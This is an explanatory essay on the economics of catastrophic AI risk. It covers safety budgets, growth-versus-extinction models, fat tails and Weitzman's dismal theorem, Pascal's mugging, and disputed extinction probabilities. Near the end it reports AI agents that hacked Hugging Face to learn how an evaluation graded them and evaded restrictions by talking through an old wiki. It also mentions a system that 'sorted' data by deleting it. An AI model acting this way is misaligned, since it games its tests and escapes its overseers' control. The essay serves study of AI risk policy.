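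Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgment. They ask us to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. Only about $10 billion of the $400 billion is for AI. Most of the rest would pay for defenses against pandemics, which they show are worth buying just to prevent another Covid, so we can learn little about AI from the total. But if extinction is counted as a $3.3 quadrillion loss, $10 billion of AI safety work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 330,000.

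On Jones's baseline guess, $400 billion would lower the risk of death by about 0.005 points, an eleventh of Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure. Both could be right for the sums they consider. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The first few billion dollars added to such a small field can fund the most promising work, while the last of several trillion would go to less promising work. Jones's formula doesn't reflect this because he derives the effect of the first billion from a guess about what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve. The case for spending tens of billions on AI safety is therefore much stronger than the case for spending a tenth of GDP.

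### How much risk growth could justify

So far, AI has appeared only as a danger. If it would also make people richer and healthier, then the cost of caution, C in the basic test, includes the benefits that people lose when they delay AI or give it up. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for those benefits. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone immediately. Society should use it if the risk is below a cutoff, which depends mainly on risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

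| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are, so a long boom can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. When risk aversion is 2 or more, well-being from consumption has an upper limit. People who live comfortably are already close to it, so even infinite wealth is not worth a large risk of death.

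The last column is very different because extra years of life don't lose value in this way. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. His society also discounts the future by 1% a year, so the combined rate at which future benefits shrink falls from 2% to 1.5%. That makes the future worth a third more, so people could accept a one-in-four chance of losing it and be no worse off on average. In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones calls the jump from about 4% to 25% or more a surprise.

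Small changes in the extinction risk matter just as much. In a simpler version of the model, AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. With a risk aversion of 1, they should use it for 40 years, when consumption will have grown 55-fold and the total risk will have reached one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, even with a risk aversion of 1.

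Jones calls these risk figures made up, and the assumed halving of mortality has no better basis. He also leaves out some reasons for caution. In the simpler version of his model, growth stops when AI use stops. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, instead assumes that the economy keeps growing at 2% without AI, which in one case shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower all his cutoffs.

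Growiec and Prettner arrive at a much stricter limit. They study an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the important decisions. It can cause extinction if its goals conflict with human survival from the start, or if they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If all goes well, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. That limit is about 45% when risk aversion is 1 and about 0.001% when risk aversion is 2.

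Much of the gap between these limits and Jones's comes from the value of life. Jones uses American policy figures, which make a year of life worth about six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption against the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, some seventy times Jones's figure. Using Jones's figure in their calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

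They also calculate how much people who had already decided to build an AI would pay to remove its danger. With a risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even after giving up that much, they would return to their original standard of living in about seven years at 30% growth.

### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom became known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers what is best for people alive now and mostly favors moving quickly. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them.

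His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building superintelligence now, instead of never, increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone at once. The condition holds for any x below 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on years of life in the distant future. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Even with the full 1,400 years, it falls to about 44% if people discount future years at 3%, Bostrom's medium rate. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

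Bostrom's more useful calculations concern when to launch. If a launch today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and another year of safety work would lower this to 18%, waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. But Bostrom assumes that 1 person in 40 dies each year, so after a year's wait each person's chance of living to see a successful launch is 82% × 39/40, or about 80%, the same as with a launch today. By this reasoning, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety work makes slow progress.

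Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 1 in 130 people. The rate is this low because most people are not yet old. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the 20% risk by 0.6 percentage points, whereas Bostrom's rate requires 2. The best delays would be longer than he calculates, though the trade-off remains.

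Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have the finished system and can test it, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full use. Houlden finds that a six-month pause that made the AI 5% or 10% less dangerous would be worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the 10% reduction. Otherwise, the delay to growth costs more than the added safety is worth.

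The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later launch, so the best date for them is earlier than for people who are young and comfortable.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and ignores what they want for anyone else. Häggström says he cares about future generations, and he guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the objection has force within cost-benefit analysis because economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the risks people choose to take. Bostrom's simplest calculation uses life expectancy instead of those choices.

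Häggström also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Cost-benefit analysis has no such requirement, so a project can pass even if most of the people at risk would have refused. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that choosing the best timeline would require weighing important factors that he leaves out.

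### Safety spending and fast development

The same method can support both heavy safety spending and fast development because it places a high value on every life, whether lost to AI, cancer or heart disease. Jones calculates a safety budget by assuming that AI is coming and asking what people should pay to make it safer. To calculate a cutoff, he takes the danger as given and asks whether the benefits justify it. One person could accept both answers, paying generously for safety research and going ahead once the risk is low enough.

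If the risk is below the cutoff, building AI is better than never building it, but building it later and more safely may be better still. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. Reducing the risk conflicts with developing AI when a safety measure works by slowing AI down, and Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development.

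The test can compare measures that delay AI with measures that don't. If AI would halve the world's death rate, as Jones supposes, then a year's delay means about 31 million more deaths. Leaving lost income aside, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points or more. Spending $10 billion on research that delays nothing is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by only 0.0003 points. If AI would lower the death rate by only a tenth, a reduction of less than 0.1 points would justify a year's delay.

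## When the expected loss has no upper bound

Homeland security spending failed the cost-benefit test when the worst loss was $5 trillion, and some AI safety spending passed it when the loss was $3.3 quadrillion. Both tests used an upper limit on the loss. Some economists argue that nobody can justify a particular limit for the very worst catastrophes, and that without a justified limit the test has no stable answer.

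### Moving the cap

Suppose that a loss is always at least 1, and that the chance of it exceeding any larger amount x is

P(L > x) = x^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. If a is 2, losses above 100 are a hundred times rarer than losses above 10. If a is 1, they are ten times rarer, and if a is 0.5, they are about three times rarer.

An analyst who caps the loss at M, counting anything larger as M, gets an expected loss of 1 plus the area under x^(−a) between 1 and M:

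| Cap (M) | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 2.0 | 7.9 | 62 |
| One million | 2.0 | 14.8 | 1,999 |
| One billion | 2.0 | 21.7 | 63,245 |

In the first column, the cap makes no practical difference to the expected loss. In the second, the expected loss grows slowly as the cap rises, and in the third, it depends almost entirely on the cap. These distributions have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average.

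The choice of cap can reverse a decision even when two analysts agree about every loss below $1 trillion. Suppose the unit is $1 million, a is 0.5, and one such loss occurs every year. A measure that costs $10 billion a year and halves the risk prevents about $1 billion of expected loss a year if the cap is $1 trillion, so it fails the test. If the cap is $1 quadrillion, the measure prevents about $32 billion a year and passes.

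Fat tails are common in real disasters. In their survey of the subject, *Understanding the Improbable*, Conte and Kelly (2021) describe their own work on American hurricanes. The bell curve that best fits the damage figures puts only 1% of storms above $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 exceeded that amount. They add that when a tail is fat, the next record can be far above the worst event so far, unlike the 100-meter record, which sprinters usually break by a tiny margin.

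### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. His "dismal theorem" appears in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), but the mathematics is general.

In his model, society consumes one unit today and an uncertain amount C in the future. The growth of consumption, y, is the logarithm of C, so a large negative y means a collapse. Economists know the shape of the distribution of y, for example a bell curve, but not its spread, s. They start by treating any spread as possible, giving each a weight proportional to s^(−k) so that larger spreads are less likely, and then update these weights using n observations.

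Any finite number of observations leaves some uncertainty about the spread of growth, so a prediction has to average over all the spreads that are still possible. If growth follows a bell curve, this average is a Student's t distribution. It closely resembles a bell curve in the middle, but its tails shrink only as a power of growth y, roughly |y|^(−(n+k)), where n is the number of observations and k is a constant. More data makes the power larger but never makes the tail thin, because a limited sample contains few rare disasters.

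The other part of the theorem concerns marginal utility, the well-being that one more unit of consumption brings, which rises as people get poorer. When risk aversion is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. In general, marginal utility is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η is risk aversion, and it grows exponentially as y falls.

As y falls, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, while the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power, so the value eventually rises faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose that n + k is 10 and risk aversion is 2. A fall of 20 in y is about a thousand times less likely than a fall of 10, but it makes an extra unit of consumption about 485 million times more valuable. Worse outcomes therefore add more and more to the average value of an extra unit, which has no upper bound. Society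 should be willing to give up almost any amount today for one unit that is certain to arrive in the future.

This result is odd because it counts losses at levels of consumption that nobody could survive. If y falls by 10, an American who now consumes $56,000 a year would have about $2.50 a year, and if it falls by 20, about a hundredth of a cent. Weitzman therefore adds a floor, below which people are dead and further losses do no more harm. He derives the floor from the "value of statistical civilization as we know it", which is something like the value of a statistical life, but for a whole society. The floor makes the answer finite, and the dismal theorem is that the answer rises without limit as the value of civilization rises.

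Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth 1,000 years of consumption and risk aversion is 2, society should give up to 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. That share falls to 33% if survival is worth 100 years of consumption and rises to 98% if it is worth 10,000. The value of a statistical life is ordinarily in the low hundreds of years of consumption, but Weitzman thinks the value for civilization should be much higher and admits that nobody knows how much higher.

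Weitzman's reply to his critics, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), calls infinity a "side show". He is more concerned that the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check. He compares two curves for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% under the fat-tailed curve and less than one in a million under the bell curve. Evidence about moderate warming can't show which curve is right.

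In Weitzman's model, ignorance is a reason to act, because the less people know about the spread of outcomes, the more probability they should give to extreme ones. This conflicts with Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinkers treat ignorance as a reason to act. His complaint still applies to anyone who ignores probabilities altogether. Weitzman does use probabilities, and he objects to analysts who set a small, uncertain one to exactly zero.

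### Nordhaus and the $10 trillion asteroid

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the standard models of climate policy, argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions: the tail must be very fat, and people must regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad.

In his best-known objection, Nordhaus imagines a tiny chance that a killer asteroid will hit the Earth, and supposes that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay, even if the probability is 10^(−20) or 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves like this, so he concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

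The asteroid objection defeats the version of the theorem without a cap, which Weitzman didn't need because he had included a cap from the start. With a cap, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle the asteroid. If each of the world's 8 billion people is valued at $10 million, which is generous because that is an American figure, extinction is an $80 quadrillion loss. Deflecting the asteroid is then worth $10 trillion only if the chance of impact is at least 1 in 8,000. If the chance is 10^(−10), deflection is worth no more than $8 million.

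Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using figures on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He measured how quickly declines become rarer as they get larger, and in most of his samples the tail exponent was between about 2.3 and 4.5. If the exponent is 3, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only when risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

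This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but it can't rule out a fat tail for extinction. Every country in the data survived, often with outside help, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

He makes a more important point about policy that the theorem omits. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they are equally likely whatever society does, so they don't affect the comparison between policies. A huge possible loss justifies spending only to the extent that the spending reduces it, and that reduction is the r in the basic test.

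### What survives the criticism

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Antony Millner (2013) sorts the objections into those about the theorem's relevance to policy, those about fat tails, and those about how the model values very low consumption. He concludes that only the last group succeeds.

The critics in the relevance group point out that an infinite value for the first unit saved doesn't mean that society should save everything. If people could be sure of carrying 10% of today's consumption into the future, their consumption could never fall below that level, and with a risk aversion of 2, an extra unit could never be worth more than 100 times what it is worth today. Millner replies that nobody can carry consumption through a catastrophe with certainty. Climate policy only makes extreme warming less likely, and if it doesn't thin the tail enough, the expected loss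 can remain infinite at every level of spending. This reply is stronger for extinction by AI, because nobody would survive to use the savings.

Other critics deny that the tail is fat. Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Millner answers that a limit on temperature isn't a limit on harm. In standard climate models, people still have something to consume even when it is hot enough to boil blood. Weitzman similarly points out that in Nordhaus's model, 10°C of warming would reduce output by only 19%. If the warming took two centuries, that loss would amount to growth of 1.9% a year instead of 2%.

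Millner accepts that Weitzman's way of representing ignorance is open to question. Another standard method starts from a probability for s that falls exponentially, which makes the predicted tail thinner. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is still infinite, because when growth follows a bell curve, that value rises with exp(η²s²/2), which grows faster than an exponential can shrink. A firm upper limit on s would make the answer finite, but someone would have to choose the limit.

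The successful objection is to Weitzman's formula for well-being, in which losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Economists use this formula because it is convenient and works well for ordinary changes in income. Millner proposes a similar formula in which well-being stays finite at zero consumption. He cites a proof that when well-being has limits, sufficiently improbable events can't change which of two policies is better.

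How improbable a catastrophe must be before it can be ignored depends on the limit set on how bad an outcome can be. If extinction is a trillion times worse than the ordinary difference between two policies, a one-in-a-billion chance of it can still decide between them. Millner's solution therefore removes the infinity, but the answer still depends on how much a society values its own survival, which was Weitzman's concern. Millner agrees that this is the central question. He adds that even if every person's well-being has a limit, their combined well-being may not, because a tiny number of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

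The uncertainty doesn't always affect the decision. Conte and Kelly report an estimate that society should give up 10% of its consumption to prevent climate change if the worst case leaves people with 0.5% of what they have now, and 99% if it leaves them with a ten-millionth. In Nordhaus's model, eliminating carbon emissions would cost only 7.4% of world output, so both figures lead to the same policy. Analysts need to know the cap on losses precisely only if plausible caps fall on both sides of the break-even point.

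### Is extinction a finite loss?

For people alive today, the loss from extinction clearly has an upper bound, because at most everyone dies. Weitzman's formula obscures this bound because it represents extinction as a state in which people go on living with almost nothing. Millner calls it "manifestly absurd" to let consumption fall to zero without any change in population. Since extinction leaves no survivors, the loss is the good lives that people would otherwise have had.

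Counting future generations raises the cap on the loss. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people at a time living for 80 years each, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. At $10 million per life, the $75 billion program from the last section would break even if the yearly risk were about 1 in 6 billion, compared with 1 in 20,000 when only living Americans count. If humanity would last a hundred times longer, the loss would be a hundred times larger, so the analyst is again moving the cap without evidence of where it should be.

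The figure of $10 million per life is also hard to justify here, because people who may never exist can't pay to reduce their own risk of dying. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) asks whether the value of a civilization is just the sum of the lives in it or something more, and considers this question a major difficulty for Weitzman's approach. Discounting sharply reduces the total. At 1% a year, an endless future with a constant population is worth about as much as 100 years without discounting. Many philosophers think it wrong to discount people's well-being merely because they live later, but even without discounting, the total would be finite if humanity's lifespan is finite.

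Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors argue that the loss is infinite. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), they measure harm by adding it up over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite, and any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis is "no longer a useful paradigm" for such risks. (They have another argument, about taking the same risk repeatedly, that doesn't depend on infinite harm.)

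The weakness in treating extinction as an infinite loss is that humanity would not have lasted forever anyway. Extinction is permanent, but it takes away only the time people would otherwise have had. And if survival did have infinite value, so would anything that made it slightly more likely, including an AI system that helped stop a pandemic.

Expected loss also can't be used to choose between policies if the possible loss is infinite. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates this with climate change. Burning more fossil fuel might destroy civilization, but cutting emissions could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarist governments to power and end in nuclear war. Both policies would then have an infinite expected loss, even though one is much more dangerous. Rendall concludes that extinction is an enormous but finite loss, so the probabilities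 can be compared again. The same argument applies to AI, because both building it and refusing to build it carry some chance of extinction.

Extinction is the upper bound on loss only if no outcome is worse. A lasting loss of human control that left billions of people alive and miserable for centuries could be worse. The harm would also be finite, but counting the lives at stake would no longer measure it.

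### Are AI losses fat-tailed?

Weitzman and Nordhaus both mention AI in passing. Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible global catastrophes, but says his intuition is to worry more about the climate. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as one of the exotic possibilities that justify careful attention to extreme events.

Weitzman suggests comparing such dangers by how much people know about them. The probability of a large asteroid strike is small and fairly well known, because astronomers can estimate it from orbits and past collisions. He thinks genetically modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants, because natural selection has already tested countless mutations. No comparable record or theory exists for AI systems more capable than people, so by this standard advanced AI is at least as uncertain as climate change.

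But a lack of knowledge isn't evidence of a fat tail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents seem to be getting rarer for a given amount of use while the largest losses are growing. Its examples are an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and a Minnesota solar company's 2025 lawsuit against Google, alleging that false AI search results had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The paper warns that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if developers make little effort to control extreme risks. This is a reasonable forecast, but two incidents are too few to establish the shape of the tail.

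*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an AI system jumps to a new state once some quantity passes a critical value. The loss is close to zero below that value and is drawn from a fat-tailed distribution above it. The fat tail is an assumption of the model. The model shows how a sudden jump could produce extreme losses, but not how likely those losses are.

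More data might not settle the matter soon, because extreme events are rare. Even for climate change, Conte and Kelly know of no study that has tested whether the estimated tail shrinks exponentially or as a power law, and for catastrophic AI failures there are no observations to test.

Decision makers can still average over the possibilities. Rendall adapts an example of Weitzman's in which an owner is considering a fire insurance policy that costs $200 a year and would pay $500,000. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. If the owner thinks the optimist is 60% likely to be right, the average probability is 0.046% and the expected loss is $230, so the insurance is worth buying. The expected loss would be $50 if the owner used only the optimist's figure. Pessimists about AI can therefore affect policy even if most people think they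 are probably wrong.

### When the benefits have a fat tail too

The expected loss in the dismal theorem is infinite partly because its formula for well-being is asymmetric. When risk aversion is above 1, well-being has an upper limit but no lower limit. If benefits are also unlimited, expected well-being may be undefined.

Suppose that AI brings a random gain and a random loss, both with the exponent a = 1 from the first example. An analyst who caps gains at one billion and losses at one million finds an expected net benefit of 6.9. Swapping the caps turns this into a net loss of 6.9. Without caps, the calculation is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. No one can therefore show that AI passes or fails the cost-benefit test by claiming that its possible benefits or harms are unlimited.

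Growiec and Prettner find that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is worth paying for even when the risk is low. This result can fail only if well-being has no upper bound, because the gains from unlimited abundance can then outweigh the loss from extinction.

### Pascal's mugging

A finite loss can still be so large that tiny probabilities dominate a decision. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named and Bostrom turned into a short dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion, so he raises the offer until the reward multiplied by that chance is worth more than the wallet. To maximize expected value, you would then have to hand over the wallet, which almost everyone thinks is foolish.

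One response is that bigger promises are less believable. If the probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. Another is to put a limit on well-being, as Millner does, so that no reward can be big enough to make up for a very small probability. But then, once a disaster is close to the limit, making it a thousand times larger barely counts as making it worse.

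A third approach is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that this was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and that such a man doesn't worry about it. The rule matches how people treat everyday risks, and it prevents someone from swaying their decisions by inventing a very unlikely catastrophe with an enormous loss.

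Whether a risk falls below Buffon's threshold depends on how someone divides it up. A regulator who ignored 10,000 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster, would be accepting a 39% chance of at least one disaster. The length of time matters too. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction this century is well above the threshold, but it works out to only about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below it. A better rule would apply the threshold to the combined risk over a long period, though someone would still have to decide which risks to combine.

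Physicists faced such a case when they considered whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses whether to require a probability far below 10^(−15) a year, and concedes that this might be too strict under some forms of cost-benefit analysis. At $10 million per life, a risk of 10^(−15) a year is an expected loss of about $80 a year if we count only people alive today, and about $1 million a year if we also count 100 trillion future lives that extinction would prevent. At probabilities this low, the decision depends almost entirely on how much those future lives count.

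This dispute doesn't apply to estimates of AI risk of 1% or more. One percent is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and people routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on giving enormous weight to the distant future. A critic who compares such an estimate to Pascal's mugging is in effect claiming that the true probability is far lower than 1%, and needs evidence for that.

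The comparison has more force against small contributions to safety. The risk may be 1%, while the chance that one researcher's work prevents the catastrophe is one in a billion. But researchers' efforts add up, which makes their position different from that of someone facing a mugger. If $10 billion of research lowers the risk by 1 in 330,000, enough to break even counting only the benefit to Americans, it is worth funding even though each of the thousands of people doing it will almost certainly make no difference.

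## Deciding when no one can defend a probability

A $10 billion research program is worth funding if it lowers the risk of human extinction by at least 1 in 330,000. Nobody can prove that it would, because nobody can prove how large the risk is. The probability of a catastrophic AI failure is a matter of opinion, and some informed estimates are more than a hundred times higher than others.

### Estimates of the risk

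In September 2026, several employees of the AI company Anthropic said online that the kind of system they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Newport (2026), a computer scientist, replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build AI too capable for people to control, or even whether it is possible. He gave no probability, but his argument implies a very small one.

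In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the median for the narrower question should have been lower.

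A tournament gives people more time to think. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distrust all these numbers, but in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) they single out the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 as the best-run exercise of its kind. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Because nobody could check forecasts that reached so far ahead, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

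| Group | Low (25th percentile) | Median | High (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of each group answered at or below the low figure, and a quarter answered at or above the high figure. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

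Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ask for the evidence behind forecasts of AI extinction, just as people would if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Their reason is that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. A forecaster could defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, reasoning from a reliable theory, or citing a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI.

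Most risk estimates come from a set of comparable past events, called a reference class. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and changing the definition of "similar" might move the estimate by 20%. Political forecasters have to use less similar events. When they estimated the chance that Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but they could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties. For extinction by AI, proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows how likely someone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

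Theory can sometimes replace experience. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record from the way impacts become rarer with size. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers predict when AI will match people by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is weak and has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

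The only remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgment. The reasons participants gave in the tournament were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. A good record of predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster can habitually exaggerate small risks without it showing in their record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If each forecaster answers a separate set of questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a judge would need about a hundred million answers to be confident which is better.

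The number is that high because hardly any of those questions concern rare events. A judge who wanted to detect the bias would ask only about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If the forecaster were right, about five of them would happen, but almost certainly none will. Such a test can therefore detect exaggeration, although a forecaster who passed it could still be wrong about AI.

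Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They also think a common scoring rule leads forecasters with a wide range in mind to report the high end, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. A cost-benefit test needs that average, as in Rendall's example of the owner with two advisers on fire insurance.

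These arguments are a good reason not to treat 3% or 10% as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Their judgment about that risk also concerns something without precedent, so it has no reference class either. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, whereas Schneier puts it on whoever proposes a change, who could just as well be the developer.

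### Tokson's reply

Tokson (2024), a law professor, replied within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. Tokson asks readers to imagine that most scientists who study a new technology tell a government agency that it could do enormous harm, but that they can't say precisely how likely this is. Few people would want the agency to wait for a precise figure. Governments already act on rough estimates about climate change, pandemics and genetically modified crops. If the state could never limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, many existing laws would have to be repealed.

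Tokson relies heavily on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave a probability of 10% or more. In the survey that Jones cites, the median was at least 10% for one wording of the question but 5% for the other. Tokson's more useful argument is that extinction by AI would require a chain of events, several of which have precedents. AI already exceeds people at chess and many other narrow tasks. AI systems have done things their designers did not want, such as the one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Capable species, including our own, have driven less capable ones to extinction. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each event in the chain and multiply the estimates together.

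Multiplying the probabilities of the links can still leave a wide range. If each of three links has a probability between 10% and 50%, given that the earlier ones have happened, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%. That is about as wide as the range among AI experts in the tournament. Breaking the problem up is still worthwhile because people can gather evidence about one link at a time.

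Some of that evidence now exists. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents got around restrictions by using an old wiki to communicate with each other. Forecasters can count incidents like these to estimate how often AI systems escape their limits, but not to estimate how often an escape would end in mass death.

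### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also set out what governments should do without probabilities. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question.

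A speculative risk still counts in the cost-benefit test. When the estimated chance of a YR4 impact was 2%, the expected loss was 2% of the damage an impact would cause, so inexpensive preparation would have been worth paying for. The chance of settling the question soon makes research more valuable and can be a reason to postpone expensive measures, but it doesn't reduce the expected loss in the meantime.

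Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means acting now so that society can limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They recommend three groups of policies that would help however AI turns out. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, for instance by funding research on risks, hiring technical experts into government and requiring AI developers to be open about their systems. The third provides direct defenses, including early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.

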